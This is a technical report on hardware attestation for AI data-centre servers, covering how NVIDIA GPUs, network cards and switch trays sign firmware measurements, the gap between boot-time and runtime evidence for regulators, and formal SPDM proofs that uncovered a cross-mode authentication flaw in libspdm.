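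| GB200 switch tray: other parts, such as power controllers | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

### Inside an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's GPU attestation begins with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to NVIDIA, the earlier Turing and Ampere chips had encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and defences against fault injection, but Hopper added measured boot and a root of trust inside the chip. Older GPUs such as the A100 therefore can't produce the same evidence. Red Hat (2026) describes Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as the third generation with confidential computing.

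Chips made for the Chinese market also have the technology. NVIDIA lists minimum firmware versions for running the H20 and H800, two models it designed to comply with US export limits, in confidential mode. A regulator interested in those models could get a signed report without waiting for new hardware.

NVIDIA publishes little about how the GPU produces this report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on a server with eight H100s. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source driver code, intercepted calls to its closed libraries, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't examine the firmware inside the chip, so some of their account is inference:

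| Processor in the GPU | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the signature on the GSP's firmware | Driver code and intercepted messages |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and runs the SPDM responder | Driver code and intercepted messages |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Has access to the identity key, produces the signed report and switches on confidential mode | Mostly patents |

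According to an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum, the FSP starts first, then the GSP, then SEC2. Some boards also have a Microchip security controller outside the GPU. On those boards, both the controller and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

The GSP's firmware ships with the driver. The driver places two signed images in ordinary memory and gives the FSP the address of the first. The FSP copies that image, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it. The first image loads and checks the second. A driver update can therefore change the GPU's firmware, so a verifier has to know which driver the server uses.

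The driver then opens an SPDM session with the responder in the GSP. Both sides derive a shared secret and use it to derive 44 keys that protect different kinds of traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

The sources disagree about which processor handles attestation. A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference assigned it to the FSP, whereas NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues also link the device's identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, although the patents give only SEC2 access to the matching key. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for security because both the FSP and SEC2 are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a customer who has to trust the whole GPU anyway, but an auditor would want to know which firmware can use the key, because a flaw in that firmware would be the most serious.

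The details may also change between generations. The driver code suggests that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP. The test server supported only one GPU per protected virtual machine, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about how several GPUs attest together.

### From certificate chain to verdict

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacturing. The GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. This follows the DICE pattern of a permanent identity and an attestation key that changes with the firmware.

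According to Gu and colleagues, a verifier checks an H100 as follows:

1. It collects five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU, and the other three, up to NVIDIA's root, come from the driver.
2. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
3. It checks each signature in the chain. It also asks NVIDIA's certificate status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
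4. It requests the report and checks the signature with the attestation certificate.
5. It reads the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (firmware stored on the GPU board) from the report. It then downloads a reference manifest for each from NVIDIA.
6. It checks the signatures on the manifests and compares the measurements in the report with the values they allow.

A reference manifest is a signed file of reference values. The GPU needs two, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, because NVIDIA releases them separately. If every check succeeds, the user can mark the GPU as ready for confidential work.

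Customers can run the verifier themselves or use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which does the same work online. Using another company's verifier doesn't remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's service, Trust Authority, checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel doesn't issue a result. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still gets the manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA.

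A regulator with its own verifier would have the same problem. It could keep copies of the manifests, but it would still need current revocation status. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the two manifests expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's certificates last until 9999. A verifier that enforces the expiry dates would need newly signed manifests from NVIDIA to check the same firmware in 2028.

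The sample result gives each GPU's model, unique identifier, driver and VBIOS versions, debug status and certificate status. A single true-or-false value summarises all the GPUs in the request, which is enough for a customer deciding whether to send data. A regulator counting chips should use the individual entries and check that no identifier appears at two sites. Each request can include at most eight GPUs, so checking 1,000 GPUs would take at least 125 requests.

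### What CPU attestation adds

A dishonest operator could alter the server software that collects the GPU's report, so confidential computing starts with the CPU. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX run a customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory and sign evidence about it. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together because the GPU relies on the protected virtual machine to manage its data.

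The combined result contains separate evidence from the two chips. Receiving this evidence in one file doesn't prove that the chips are in the same server, and researchers have exploited this gap with borrowed GPU reports.

CPU attestation also covers only part of the server. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the BMC and the peripheral devices. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even if these parts are compromised, so it does not need to check what firmware they run. This suits a bank renting a GPU, but it is less useful to a regulator who wants to know which parts are in the machine and whether any have been modified.

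### Network cards and data processing units

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and the NVLink6 switch chip, all of which use SPDM 1.1, released in 2020.

The December 2025 edition lists eight supported requests (NVIDIA, 2025). Seven make up the basic exchange, from negotiating a version to reading signed measurements. The eighth lets a requester collect an answer the device needed more time to prepare. None of the requests sets up an encrypted session, so anyone who controls the management bus can probably read the measurements, though they can't forge the signature.

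ConnectX-9's certificates follow DICE. According to NVIDIA, the top three are part of the firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into protected memory. The card creates the rest each time it starts. Owners can install their own chains in spare slots, but SPDM added messages for this only in version 1.2, so owners presumably need another method. BlueField-3 has a similar arrangement.

A verifier needs NVIDIA's own tables to interpret the measurements. For ConnectX-7, NVIDIA lists a hash of security settings from fuses and straps (pins whose wiring sets options at power-up), then hashes of the first changeable code and the next boot stage. The settings hash has the SPDM label for mutable firmware, although DMTF defines a separate type for hardware configuration.

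NVIDIA limits its reference manifest to measurements that affect the device's security. Although the fuses clearly do, the manifest omits this fuse measurement, probably because the value varies between cards and one reference value would not fit them all. An owner can record a card's value at installation and compare it later, and a regulator that inspected cards before export could do the same.

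NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists downloadable manifests for the three ConnectX models and BlueField-3. The NVLink6 chip isn't on that list, although NVIDIA's measurement table marks most of the chip's values as part of a manifest. The manifests follow a draft of the CoRIM format, and NVIDIA warns that they may change when the format is final. A regulator that builds its own verifier should expect to revise it.

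NVIDIA lists two attestation targets on a single BlueField-3 card, so one card can require more than one check. An internal root of trust holds the measurements of the card's Arm processors and network part, while a separate security chip covers its BMC. A verifier that queries only the first gets no information about the BMC. Both requests go through the BMC and require its password. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* specifies that the requester supplies a 32-byte nonce.

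### A separate security chip for each part

In the GB200 switch tray, by contrast, the BMC, FPGA, CPU firmware and two NVSwitch chips each have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that holds the signing key. According to NVIDIA, each protected part stores its firmware in two flash memories. The external root of trust measures the contents of both, along with the two internal memory regions that hold its own firmware, and signs the results.

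An outside verifier can reach these security chips only through the tray's BMC. It logs in over the management network and sends a nonce, and the BMC collects the signed measurements. An administrator can also request the measurements from the tray's operating system, whose manual (NVIDIA, March 2026) lists the same five components. If that request omits the nonce, the BMC generates one, so a remote verifier that wants proof that the measurements are fresh should always supply its own.

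The tray's TPM covers the operating system's bootloaders and part of the UEFI settings. The BMC can't provide the TPM's evidence, but the operating system can provide it along with the five SPDM responses. A full check of a switch tray therefore has to go at least partly through the operating system.

The BMC can't change a signed measurement without invalidating the signature, but it can withhold one. Its Redfish record also links each root of trust to the part it protects, and that link is outside the signed data. The verifier can't distinguish the two NVSwitch chips by their firmware hashes either, because they normally run the same firmware and share one set of reference values. To know which chip a measurement came from, the verifier has to record in advance which certificate belongs to which position.

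A tray can briefly fail the comparison during a legitimate update, because NVIDIA publishes three manifests for the tray, one for each update package, and expects both flash memories for a part to have the same contents. NVIDIA also leaves serial numbers out of the manifests and tells verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. This makes sense for checking firmware, but a regulator tracking individual trays would want to keep the serial numbers.

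The newer NVLink6 switch chip appears to measure itself. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists hashes of the chip's firmware and settings, two SVNs, and values that should match its DICE certificates. It also includes a record of debug tokens, which are signed permissions to unlock debugging or support functions. For each kind of token, one bit shows whether it is in use and another shows whether someone has applied it since the last reset, so an engineer who unlocks the chip and locks it again leaves a trace until the next reset. The expected value of all these bits in the manifest is zero.

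### What an unchecked part could do

Several types of parts tend to have weaker attestation coverage than GPUs and network cards. The table lists what altered firmware in each part could do, based on the part's job rather than on reported attacks.

| Part | Possible effect of altered firmware | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Installs old firmware, changes boot settings, or blocks attestation requests | Minimum SVNs and signed evidence from the other parts |
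| PCIe switch | Copies, drops or changes traffic between the CPU and GPUs | Encryption between the CPU and GPU |
| NVLink switch | Copies or corrupts data that GPUs exchange during training | Encryption between GPUs, where supported |
| Retimer | Corrupts or slows a link, and may be able to copy some traffic | Encryption and error checking |
| Power controller | Shuts down or damages a chip, or disturbs its voltage so that it makes errors | Voltage limits and fault detection in the chip |
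| Programmable logic | Starts a chip before its firmware has passed a check | The chip's own secure boot |

The BMC is the most serious case because it can reach many other parts, and researchers have found flaws in BMC firmware. The power controller is easier to overlook. Fault injection normally requires an attacker to attach equipment to the board, but a power controller already controls the supply voltage. Whether it could change the voltage quickly and precisely enough to inject a fault depends on the hardware.

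Encryption reduces the need to trust a PCIe switch, but tests by Gu and colleagues suggest that some trust is still needed. They found that one channel between the driver and the H100 encrypts commands but leaves headers and queue positions unencrypted. An attacker who changes the queue positions could reorder, repeat or omit commands without decrypting them. The tests covered memory shared with the host, but a malicious PCIe switch could probably interfere with the same data in transit.

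Confidential mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the rest of the server. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations on an H100, and 1,042 of them still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

### Why small parts often have no key or no route

A signing key needs protected storage, cryptographic code or circuits, and a manufacturer that certifies each unit. The added cost is minor for a GPU but significant for a power controller that sells for a few dollars. A larger part such as a PCIe switch can more easily absorb it, so a buyer should ask whether the exact model supports attestation.

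A part with a key also needs a way to deliver its evidence. Sun (2023), in *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support*, proposed a way for OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, to collect it. On MCTP connections, the BMC looks up which devices support SPDM and contacts only those. On PCIe, it can't tell in advance whether a device with a suitable mailbox supports SPDM, so the operator has to supply a list of models. Neither method would cover a retimer on a simple control bus without MCTP.

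The BMC can still show a firmware version for many of these parts. For example, NVIDIA's firmware list for the DGX B200 includes versions for its retimers, PCIe switches and programmable logic. But an unsigned version number doesn't prove which firmware is running, because altered firmware can report the number of the release it replaced.

### What the open specifications require

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) divides the work between the platform and its attesters. The platform must identify the devices present, collect their measurements, check the certificates and signatures, and then accept each device or respond to any problem. Each attester needs an unchangeable hardware root of trust, a unique identity, secure boot, and the ability to return signed measurements. The manufacturer must provide a statement of how its device meets the requirements,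 which an export rule could also require.

Attesters in this specification don't check one another. A storage controller may pass messages to a drive behind it, but the platform has to verify both. This makes it clear which device signed what and prevents a compromised controller from approving the drive. However, it leaves no attester responsible for a retimer that can't attest, so the platform needs another source, such as the manufacturer's parts list, to show that the retimer exists.

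OpenBMC provides part of the platform's side of attestation. Sun's design publishes each device's certificates and signed measurements through Redfish. It also records which component a root of trust protects and whether the root of trust is built in or separate. The BMC takes some of this information from configuration files. Sun notes that there is no universal way to match a device's PCIe address to its entry in the server's inventory, so vendors have to supply the mapping themselves. If the mapping is wrong, the BMC can attach a valid signature to the wrong part.

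OpenPRoT moves this work from the BMC to a dedicated root of trust for the platform, and can appraise the other parts itself. Integrators can add plug-ins that translate older or proprietary formats, but a plug-in can't create evidence for a part that produces none.

NVIDIA's network products do not meet OpenPRoT's minimum of SPDM 1.2. They also do not meet its requirements for certificate request and installation messages, or for the ability to take fresh measurements, which NVIDIA does not list for these products. An integrator who wanted OpenPRoT to check NVIDIA's SPDM 1.1 parts would probably have to add support for the older version.

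### Checking the flash instead of the part

The Open Compute Project allows a root of trust to be separate from the device it attests, as on NVIDIA's switch tray. This is a practical remedy for parts without a key. Without changing the part itself, a designer can place a security chip next to a BMC or an FPGA to read the flash memory that holds the firmware and sign the result.

If an intruder gains control of the network and overwrites one of the two firmware copies for an NVSwitch chip, the external root of trust measures the altered copy, and the verifier finds that the hash doesn't match the manifest. The external root of trust therefore works well against remote tampering with stored firmware, which is one of the main attacks a data-centre owner has to worry about.

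But if a dishonest supplier replaces the switch chip with a modified one that can run the same firmware, the flash contents and their measurement stay the same. The certificate proves that the security chip is genuine, but not who made the switch chip beside it. The check would also miss changes to code in the switch chip's own ROM, or a board altered so that the chip loads its firmware from a different memory.

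The measurement doesn't prove which image is running either, since an updated part can keep running its old firmware until it restarts.

Two design choices can close some of these gaps. If the external root of trust keeps the part switched off until the firmware passes, the firmware it checked is more likely to be the firmware that runs. A second root of trust inside the part helps more, because it can check the firmware after it reaches the part. The H100 can have both, so the FSP's boot ROM would still reject unsigned firmware if someone bypassed the external controller.

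Unlike a remote intruder, an owner who can open the tray could replace or remove the part that the external root of trust protects. The root of trust and its flash memories could in principle keep producing valid evidence afterward. A regulator that relied on this evidence to track switch chips would also need inspections or tamper-evident seals to confirm that the original chips were still in place.

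## Measurements taken at boot and the state of a running device

A device can put a fresh signature on a measurement taken at boot weeks earlier, and an intruder may have changed the firmware's behaviour since then. The table follows a hypothetical GPU through one day.

| Time | Event | Recorded hash | What the GPU is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The GPU starts and its boot code hashes the firmware | 7c41 | The published firmware |
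| 11:00 | An intruder exploits a memory flaw | 7c41 | Firmware that behaves differently |
| 12:00 | A verifier sends a fresh nonce and the GPU signs its answer | 7c41 | Firmware that behaves differently |
| 13:00 | The GPU restarts and hashes the firmware again | 7c41 | The published firmware, with the same flaw |

The nonce proves only that the signature is seconds old. The answer at 12:00 passes every check even though the hash in it is three hours old, which security researchers call the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

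A second hash of the instructions at 12:00 might not reveal the attack either. It would differ from 7c41 if the intruder had overwritten instructions in memory, but it would still be 7c41 if the intruder had changed only data, such as a number that sets a limit.

### What SPDM offers

SPDM 1.4 has several features that could narrow the gap:

| Feature | What a component with this feature does | Required? |
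|---|---|---|
| Fresh measurements | Recomputes all its measurements on request, without a reset | No |
| Extension log | Adds an entry when, for example, it loads or updates firmware | No |
| Change event | Notifies a subscribed requester that a measurement has changed | No |
| Pre-update event | Gives notice of an update that will change a measurement | No |
| Device mode | Reports debugging and modes such as recovery | No |
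| Session end | Closes a secure session after a live update changes a measurement | Yes, if it supports sessions, unless the requester leaves the choice to the component |

Every component must report whether it offers fresh measurements, using a flag in the mandatory CAPABILITIES message. If the flag is 0, the component may return values from its last reset, and DMTF tells a requester that needs newer ones to have the component reset first. If the flag is 1, the component is supposed to recompute them. This gives little assurance if the intruder controls the firmware that recomputes them, since that firmware can return 7c41 again.

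Events work only inside a secure session. A component that offers them is required to support only one type, a notice that earlier events were lost. The pre-update event lets the requester ask for the new measurements in advance and close the session if they are unacceptable, but the requester can't stop the update. In the example, the attack at 11:00 would trigger no event unless the component re-measured itself. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat the absence of events as evidence that nothing changed.

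The extension log is better suited to planned changes. DMTF's example log has 11 entries and includes a patch to the boot ROM, loaded after the boot firmware. The manufacturer decides which events to log and whether the log survives a reset. If the log survives, the component can also record resets in it.

A component can report whether debugging is active now, whether it has been active since the last reset, and whether anyone has used invasive debugging since the component left manufacturing. The last item could interest a regulator because a restart shouldn't clear it. As with the flags in DICE certificates, a zero indicates no such debugging only if the component states that it can report that item.

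Few of these features are likely to help with the network parts in today's NVIDIA servers. Those parts use SPDM 1.1, which predates events and extension logs, and NVIDIA doesn't list fresh measurements among their capabilities. A verifier should therefore assume that their measurements date from the last reset.

### What changes after boot

Some changes after boot are routine firmware updates. Gu and colleagues note that shipping GPU firmware with the driver makes it easier to update at run time. When an update is pending, an SPDM requester can ask for either the current measurements or those that will apply after the update, so a verifier that receives measurements from another party has to check which set it was given.

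Configuration registers, which control how the hardware behaves, can also change. According to Gu and colleagues, an administrator on the host can freely read and modify the GPU's control registers and memory when confidential mode is off. A hash of the settings taken at 09:00 won't show a change the administrator makes at 11:00. A regulator can't assume that owners will use confidential mode, which exists to protect a customer's data from the operator.

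Microcode, which determines how a processor carries out its instructions, can change after the first measurements because on many CPUs the operating system can load a newer version. A verifier that reads only the boot record may then reject a processor that has already received a fix, or miss the newer version.

The largest group is data in working memory, such as pointers, queues, permission tables and temporary keys. This data changes constantly during correct operation, so a manufacturer can't publish a reference value for it. An intruder can do as much damage by changing one permission bit as by replacing the firmware.

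### Four remedies

The next table applies four proposed remedies to three versions of the attack at 11:00. It assumes that each remedy works as designed.

| Remedy | Instructions overwritten | Only data changed | Intruder restores everything by 11:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware hashes the code again at 12:00 | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Forced reset before the check | Removes it without revealing it | Removes it without revealing it | Finds nothing to remove |
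| Control-flow attestation | Detects it if the program leaves its permitted paths | Misses it if the program stays on those paths | Can still report it from a protected record |
| Keys that depend on state | Withdraws the key if something else detects the change | Leaves the key available | Leaves the key available |

Hardware that measures a running part needs to read the part's working memory. The external roots of trust in NVIDIA's switch tray read flash memory, so on their own they would miss an intruder who changed only the copy of the code in working memory.

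*PDRIMA* (2025) describes a software version for the protected environment on Arm processors. It hashes a component again when

T(now) − T(last check) > interval

and compares the result with the value it recorded earlier. After a mismatch, it blocks the call or raises an alert, and it logs every check. *PDRIMA* re-hashes only the static segments, which shouldn't change during operation. This avoids false alarms but leaves out the data an intruder might prefer to change.

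The measuring code also needs protection. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) puts the code and its records in a memory domain that the application can't modify, even after the application turns hostile. The security argument depends on seven conditions, one being that the expected application, including its calls to the measuring code, loaded correctly. Runtime evidence of this kind therefore still depends on a good load-time measurement.

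The timing of the checks also matters. *ESAU* (2026), an attestation design for large groups of connected devices, describes an attack in which a device behaves maliciously most of the time but has the correct software in place during each check. It recommends choosing the interval between checks according to the threat, the security required and the computing power available.

Checks at unpredictable times are harder to evade. Suppose an intruder keeps altered code on a device for ten minutes in every hour. If checks always happen on the hour and the intruder avoids those times, no check will find the code. One check at a random moment in each hour has a one-in-six chance of finding it, and the chance of at least one detection in 24 hours is about 99%. This assumes the intruder can't anticipate a check in time to remove the code.

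A forced reset is the simplest remedy, but also the most disruptive. A GPU in the middle of a training run loses any work since the last saved copy. The reset gives the verifier a new measurement and clears code that existed only in memory. But it destroys the traces of what happened between 11:00 and 12:00, and the intruder can use the same flaw again at 13:05. An owner who wanted to hide earlier activity would probably welcome a reset before each inspection. The DMTF specification does not define how to reset a component, so a remote regulator also needs evidence that the reset took place.

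Control-flow attestation examines the path a program takes through its own code. Many attacks on memory redirect a program by overwriting a function's return address. *RunPBA* (2025) describes a working prototype for Arm microcontrollers that uses PACBTI, a processor feature that authenticates return addresses and restricts where indirect jumps can land. The prototype detects attempts to redirect the program and includes them in the device's attestation. According to the paper's discussion of earlier work, extra checks can make a system unsuitable for real-time tasks and increase its energy use.

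The prototypes in *RunPBA* and *PDRIMA* are for small Arm devices or the protected part of an Arm processor, so their results can't establish how much overhead the same methods would add on a GPU. A GPU's management firmware is a more realistic place to start because it runs on a few small processors. Recording the execution path of every program on the GPU's thousands of arithmetic units would be a much larger task.

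Keys that depend on a device's state are good at enforcing a decision, but they work only if something detects the attack. DICE gives altered firmware different keys at the next start, and Caliptra erases secrets when someone switches on debugging. In the example, however, nothing the chip measures has changed at 11:00, so the signing key stays available and the altered firmware can request signatures.

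### What NVIDIA means by "at run time"

In its announcement of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA says a software agent obtains measurements from the GPU "at run time". NVIDIA's verification service checks the signed result daily or on demand, and the owner sees a pass or fail. Fleet Intelligence attests Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but only monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

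The phrase could equally mean that the GPU hashes its firmware again every day or that the agent asks a running GPU to sign the values from its last boot. NVIDIA's announcement gives the time of the request but not when the GPU computes the hashes.

The study by Gu and colleagues doesn't settle this question either. The H100's attestation key depends on firmware measurements, so the chip must have at least some of them before it can sign. But the firmware that fills in the report is closed and could still repeat the hashing when a request arrives.

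Other companies use similar wording. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes measurements "obtained via SPDM at runtime" from the MA35D, an accelerator card. One is a string of version numbers for three firmware components, which the card can report without hashing anything. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) classes remote attestation in general as runtime integrity, in contrast to secure and measured boot. By that definition, even a hash taken at boot three weeks ago counts as runtime evidence if the verifier requests it today.

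Until NVIDIA publishes whether the GPU recomputes its measurements, a verifier should assume that it signs stored values. An owner could probably find out more by adding logging to the open-source driver, as Gu and colleagues did. This should reveal the fresh-measurement flag in the GPU's CAPABILITIES message. A flag of 0 would mean that the GPU may return boot-time values. A flag of 1 would mean that the GPU is required to recompute them, though outsiders still couldn't confirm which processor does so.

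### Firmware identity and workload identity

Two GPUs can both report the hash 7c41 while one trains a language model and the other simulates the weather. Their evidence can be identical apart from the chips' identities, the nonces and the signatures, because the firmware is the same and the workloads are loaded after boot. Gu and colleagues describe how a GPU in confidential mode fetches encrypted programs from ordinary memory and decrypts them into its protected memory before running them. Loading and running these programs doesn't change a hash taken at boot.

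A good boot measurement identifies the firmware that started, but not the model, the size of the training run or the customer. A regulator who wants to know whether a chip was used to train a particular model needs other evidence.

Hashing the GPU's memory would not provide a usable measurement of its running state. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested each have 80 GB of memory. At an assumed 10 GB per second, one hash would take eight seconds, and during training the contents would change in that time. Nobody could publish a reference value in advance either, because the weights don't exist until training produces them.

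Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, temperature and utilisation, which can indicate how busy a chip is, but heavy use is consistent with both AI training and weather simulation. Its agent runs on the owner's machine, and the source code is public, so the owner can check what it sends. A regulator would have to consider that a dishonest owner could run a modified copy.

Identifying a finished model is more feasible, because its weights no longer change. A measured program inside a protected virtual machine could hash the model file, load it onto the GPU and include the hash in its evidence. The verifier would have to trust that program, the CPU that protects it and the link to the GPU. The evidence would cover only the work that went through the program, and the owner could later run a different model by bypassing the program.

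To close that gap, the GPU's firmware would have to refuse work from any other program. A boot measurement could confirm that the GPU had started with firmware that has this restriction. But an owner who exploited a memory flaw at 11:00 could still switch the restriction off, and the measurement signed at 12:00 would not show the change.

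## Formal proofs about SPDM and the attack they uncovered

A measurement is useful only if nobody can forge or alter it on its way to the verifier. SPDM's nonces and signatures are supposed to prevent this. Within the limits of its model, a formal proof can cover every possible message sequence, while testers can try only some.

### How a symbolic proof works

Researchers first describe the protocol as a set of rules, such as "a component that receives a challenge returns a signature over the nonce". They then assume an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, drop, change, reorder and invent messages.

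This kind of model assumes perfect cryptography. It represents a signature as an abstract symbol instead of a string of bits, which is why researchers call the method symbolic. An attacker can produce the signature only with the private key, so the model excludes weak algorithms and lucky guesses.

Finally, the researchers state the properties they want to prove. A simplified property for measurements is:

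Accepts(requester, K, m) at time i ⇒ Sends(component, K, m) at some time t < i

Whenever a requester accepts measurement m under key K, the component that holds K must have sent exactly m earlier.

Tamarin, a program for such proofs, searches for a run of the protocol that violates the property, working backwards from the violation. If every path ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of devices and sessions. If Tamarin finds such a run, it returns it as an attack. For example, if components signed the nonce but not the measurement, Tamarin would find a run in which the attacker replaces the measurement in transit.

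The search can also go on without ever reaching an answer. Researchers then guide it by proving intermediate statements first.

### Separate proofs for each mode

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) presented the first formal models of the protocol, based on version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper.

The two sides of an SPDM session can authenticate each other with certificates, a secret key they already share, or public keys they received in advance. Tamarin couldn't process all three modes in one model, so the team built one model for each mode and another for attestation outside a session.

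| Model | Properties that held | Longest proof |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation outside a session | Component authentication, measurement integrity | 6 seconds |
| Session with certificates | Component authentication, mutual authentication, secrecy | 249 seconds |
| Session with pre-shared public keys | Mutual authentication, secrecy | 33 seconds |
| Session with a pre-shared secret key | Mutual authentication, secrecy | 13 seconds |

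Mutual authentication here means that both sides also agree on the transcript and the session secret. Secrecy means that the attacker doesn't learn that secret, except when a component lets anonymous requesters open a session, because the attacker can then be the requester.

The team also proved that stealing a session's current keys doesn't reveal the keys from before the last update. To prove this, they had to limit each side to taking each step only once per session.

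The result for measurements applies only to signed ones. It holds even without a successful challenge beforehand. DMTF recommends the challenge, but Cremers and colleagues found no need for it under their assumptions about the attacker.

They did find several weaknesses in the design. In pre-shared key mode, the component's nonce is optional, and without it an attacker can replay an old handshake. Version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* acknowledges this and requires the nonce from any component that can generate one. It adds that the replayed session leaks no secrets as long as the old keys remain safe.

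The 2023 study could not rule out attacks that combine messages from different modes. Cremers and colleagues wrote that a complete model seemed beyond the reach of any existing method.

### An attack across two handshakes

A year later, in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) managed to put all three modes and the attestation messages into one model of about 3,800 lines, more than twice as long as the largest earlier one. While they were trying to prove mutual authentication for pre-shared key mode, Tamarin found an attack that required no keys and no false certificate.

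The cause was that two handshakes shared the same stored keys. Each handshake has an opening exchange, which produces temporary keys, and a finishing message, which the requester authenticates with one of them. The same kind of key means something different in each mode:

| | Certificate mode | Pre-shared key mode |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the temporary keys | Key pairs that any requester can generate | A secret that only the two sides should know |
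| What a correct finishing message proves | Nobody altered the handshake | The requester knows the secret |

The component didn't record which mode had produced the keys in its memory. It could therefore open a session in certificate mode with an unauthenticated party and later accept that party's finishing message for pre-shared key mode. Because the message matched the stored keys, the component authenticated that party as a holder of the pre-shared key.

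Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack on version 2.3.1 of libspdm, DMTF's reference code, with an emulated component that ran unmodified code. They found the same flaw in a Rust implementation, the only other one with pre-shared key mode that they could access. They didn't test physical devices, so the experiment doesn't show how many products were vulnerable.

The attack lets an attacker pose as a trusted requester, but it doesn't help a counterfeit component pass attestation. The damage is therefore limited for a verifier that only reads signed measurements. It would be much more serious if a chip accepted operating permissions from a regulator and relied on this handshake to recognise the regulator, because the chip's owner could then impersonate the regulator and issue the permissions itself.

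### Which versions have the flaw

The flaw is CVE-2023-31127 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. DMTF published its advisory in May 2023, about a year and a half before the full paper appeared. According to the catalogue entry, MITRE's *DMTF-2023-0001* (2023), a component is vulnerable only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It supports sessions based on temporary key pairs.
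- It also supports the form of pre-shared key mode in which both sides contribute to the session keys.
- It requires mutual authentication.

The attacker also has to reach the component over a nearby network. In a server, this could be the management network, which the owner controls.

NVIDIA's network cards don't appear to meet the conditions, because NVIDIA lists no session requests for them. Caliptra's SPDM responder shouldn't be vulnerable either, because CHIPS Alliance lists the certificate-based handshake for it but no pre-shared key messages.

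MITRE rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10, while OSV's *DMTF-2023-0001* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives 9.0 for the same ratings of access and damage. The standard formula also gives 9.0, so 9.1 is probably a mistake. Both scores count as critical. As of January 2025, MITRE's entry recorded no exploitation.

The entry is also inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its description says releases "prior to version 2.3.1", but its version field covers everything below 2.3.2. The version field must be right, because Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on 2.3.1.

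| Software or specification | Status |
|---|---|
| libspdm 1.0.0 to 2.3.1 | Vulnerable |
| libspdm 2.3.2 | Corrected |
| SPDM 1.1 to 1.2.1 | Disputed |
| SPDM 1.3 and 1.4 | Corrected |

MITRE and Cremers and colleagues disagree about whether the fault was only in the code. According to MITRE's entry, the specification doesn't contain the vulnerability, and the session hashes should have failed. NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail* repeats MITRE's text, so it isn't independent confirmation. Cremers and colleagues argue that the specification itself allowed the attack. It required the component to hash the opening messages of pre-shared key mode, but there were none, so both sides could treat them as empty and get matching hashes.

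I find the researchers' account more convincing because DMTF later added a rule that forbids the switch. SPDM 1.3.0 requires the component to check that a session ending with the certificate-mode message also began in that mode. Cremers and colleagues cite a matching rule in 1.3.0 for pre-shared key mode, and version 1.4 contains both rules. A buyer still needs to ask which library release a product uses, because a new specification doesn't change firmware that is already installed.

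### The fix and its proof

Cremers and colleagues proposed a small change to libspdm's code. The requester's side already had a yes-or-no flag for pre-shared key mode. Under their proposal, the component would set the same flag when a session opens and check it before accepting a finishing message. After adding this check to their model, they used Tamarin to prove authentication, secrecy and measurement integrity in every mode where those properties apply. The main proofs and their intermediate steps took less than three hours. DMTF released its patch about two months after the team's report.

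The flag distinguishes the pre-shared secret key mode from the other two modes, certificates and pre-shared public keys, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. SPDM also uses the same identifier for both. Cremers and colleagues warn that variations of the attack between these two modes might therefore be possible on a small chip that saves memory by keeping certificates from several connections in one place. They recommend storing the exact mode.

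One step in the proof also relies on human reasoning. Many modern protocols label each key with its purpose when they derive it, but SPDM relies on differences deep inside the transcripts to keep the keys of different modes apart. Tamarin had difficulty using those differences, so the team checked them by hand and added labels to the model. Their reasoning seems sound, but Tamarin's proof applies to a model that differs slightly from the protocol DMTF specifies.

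### Why the separate proofs missed the attack

The 2023 proofs were correct, but they did not cover the attack, which requires combining pre-shared key mode with the certificate handshake. The model of pre-shared key mode contained no certificate handshake, so the component in that model could never hold the wrong keys in memory.

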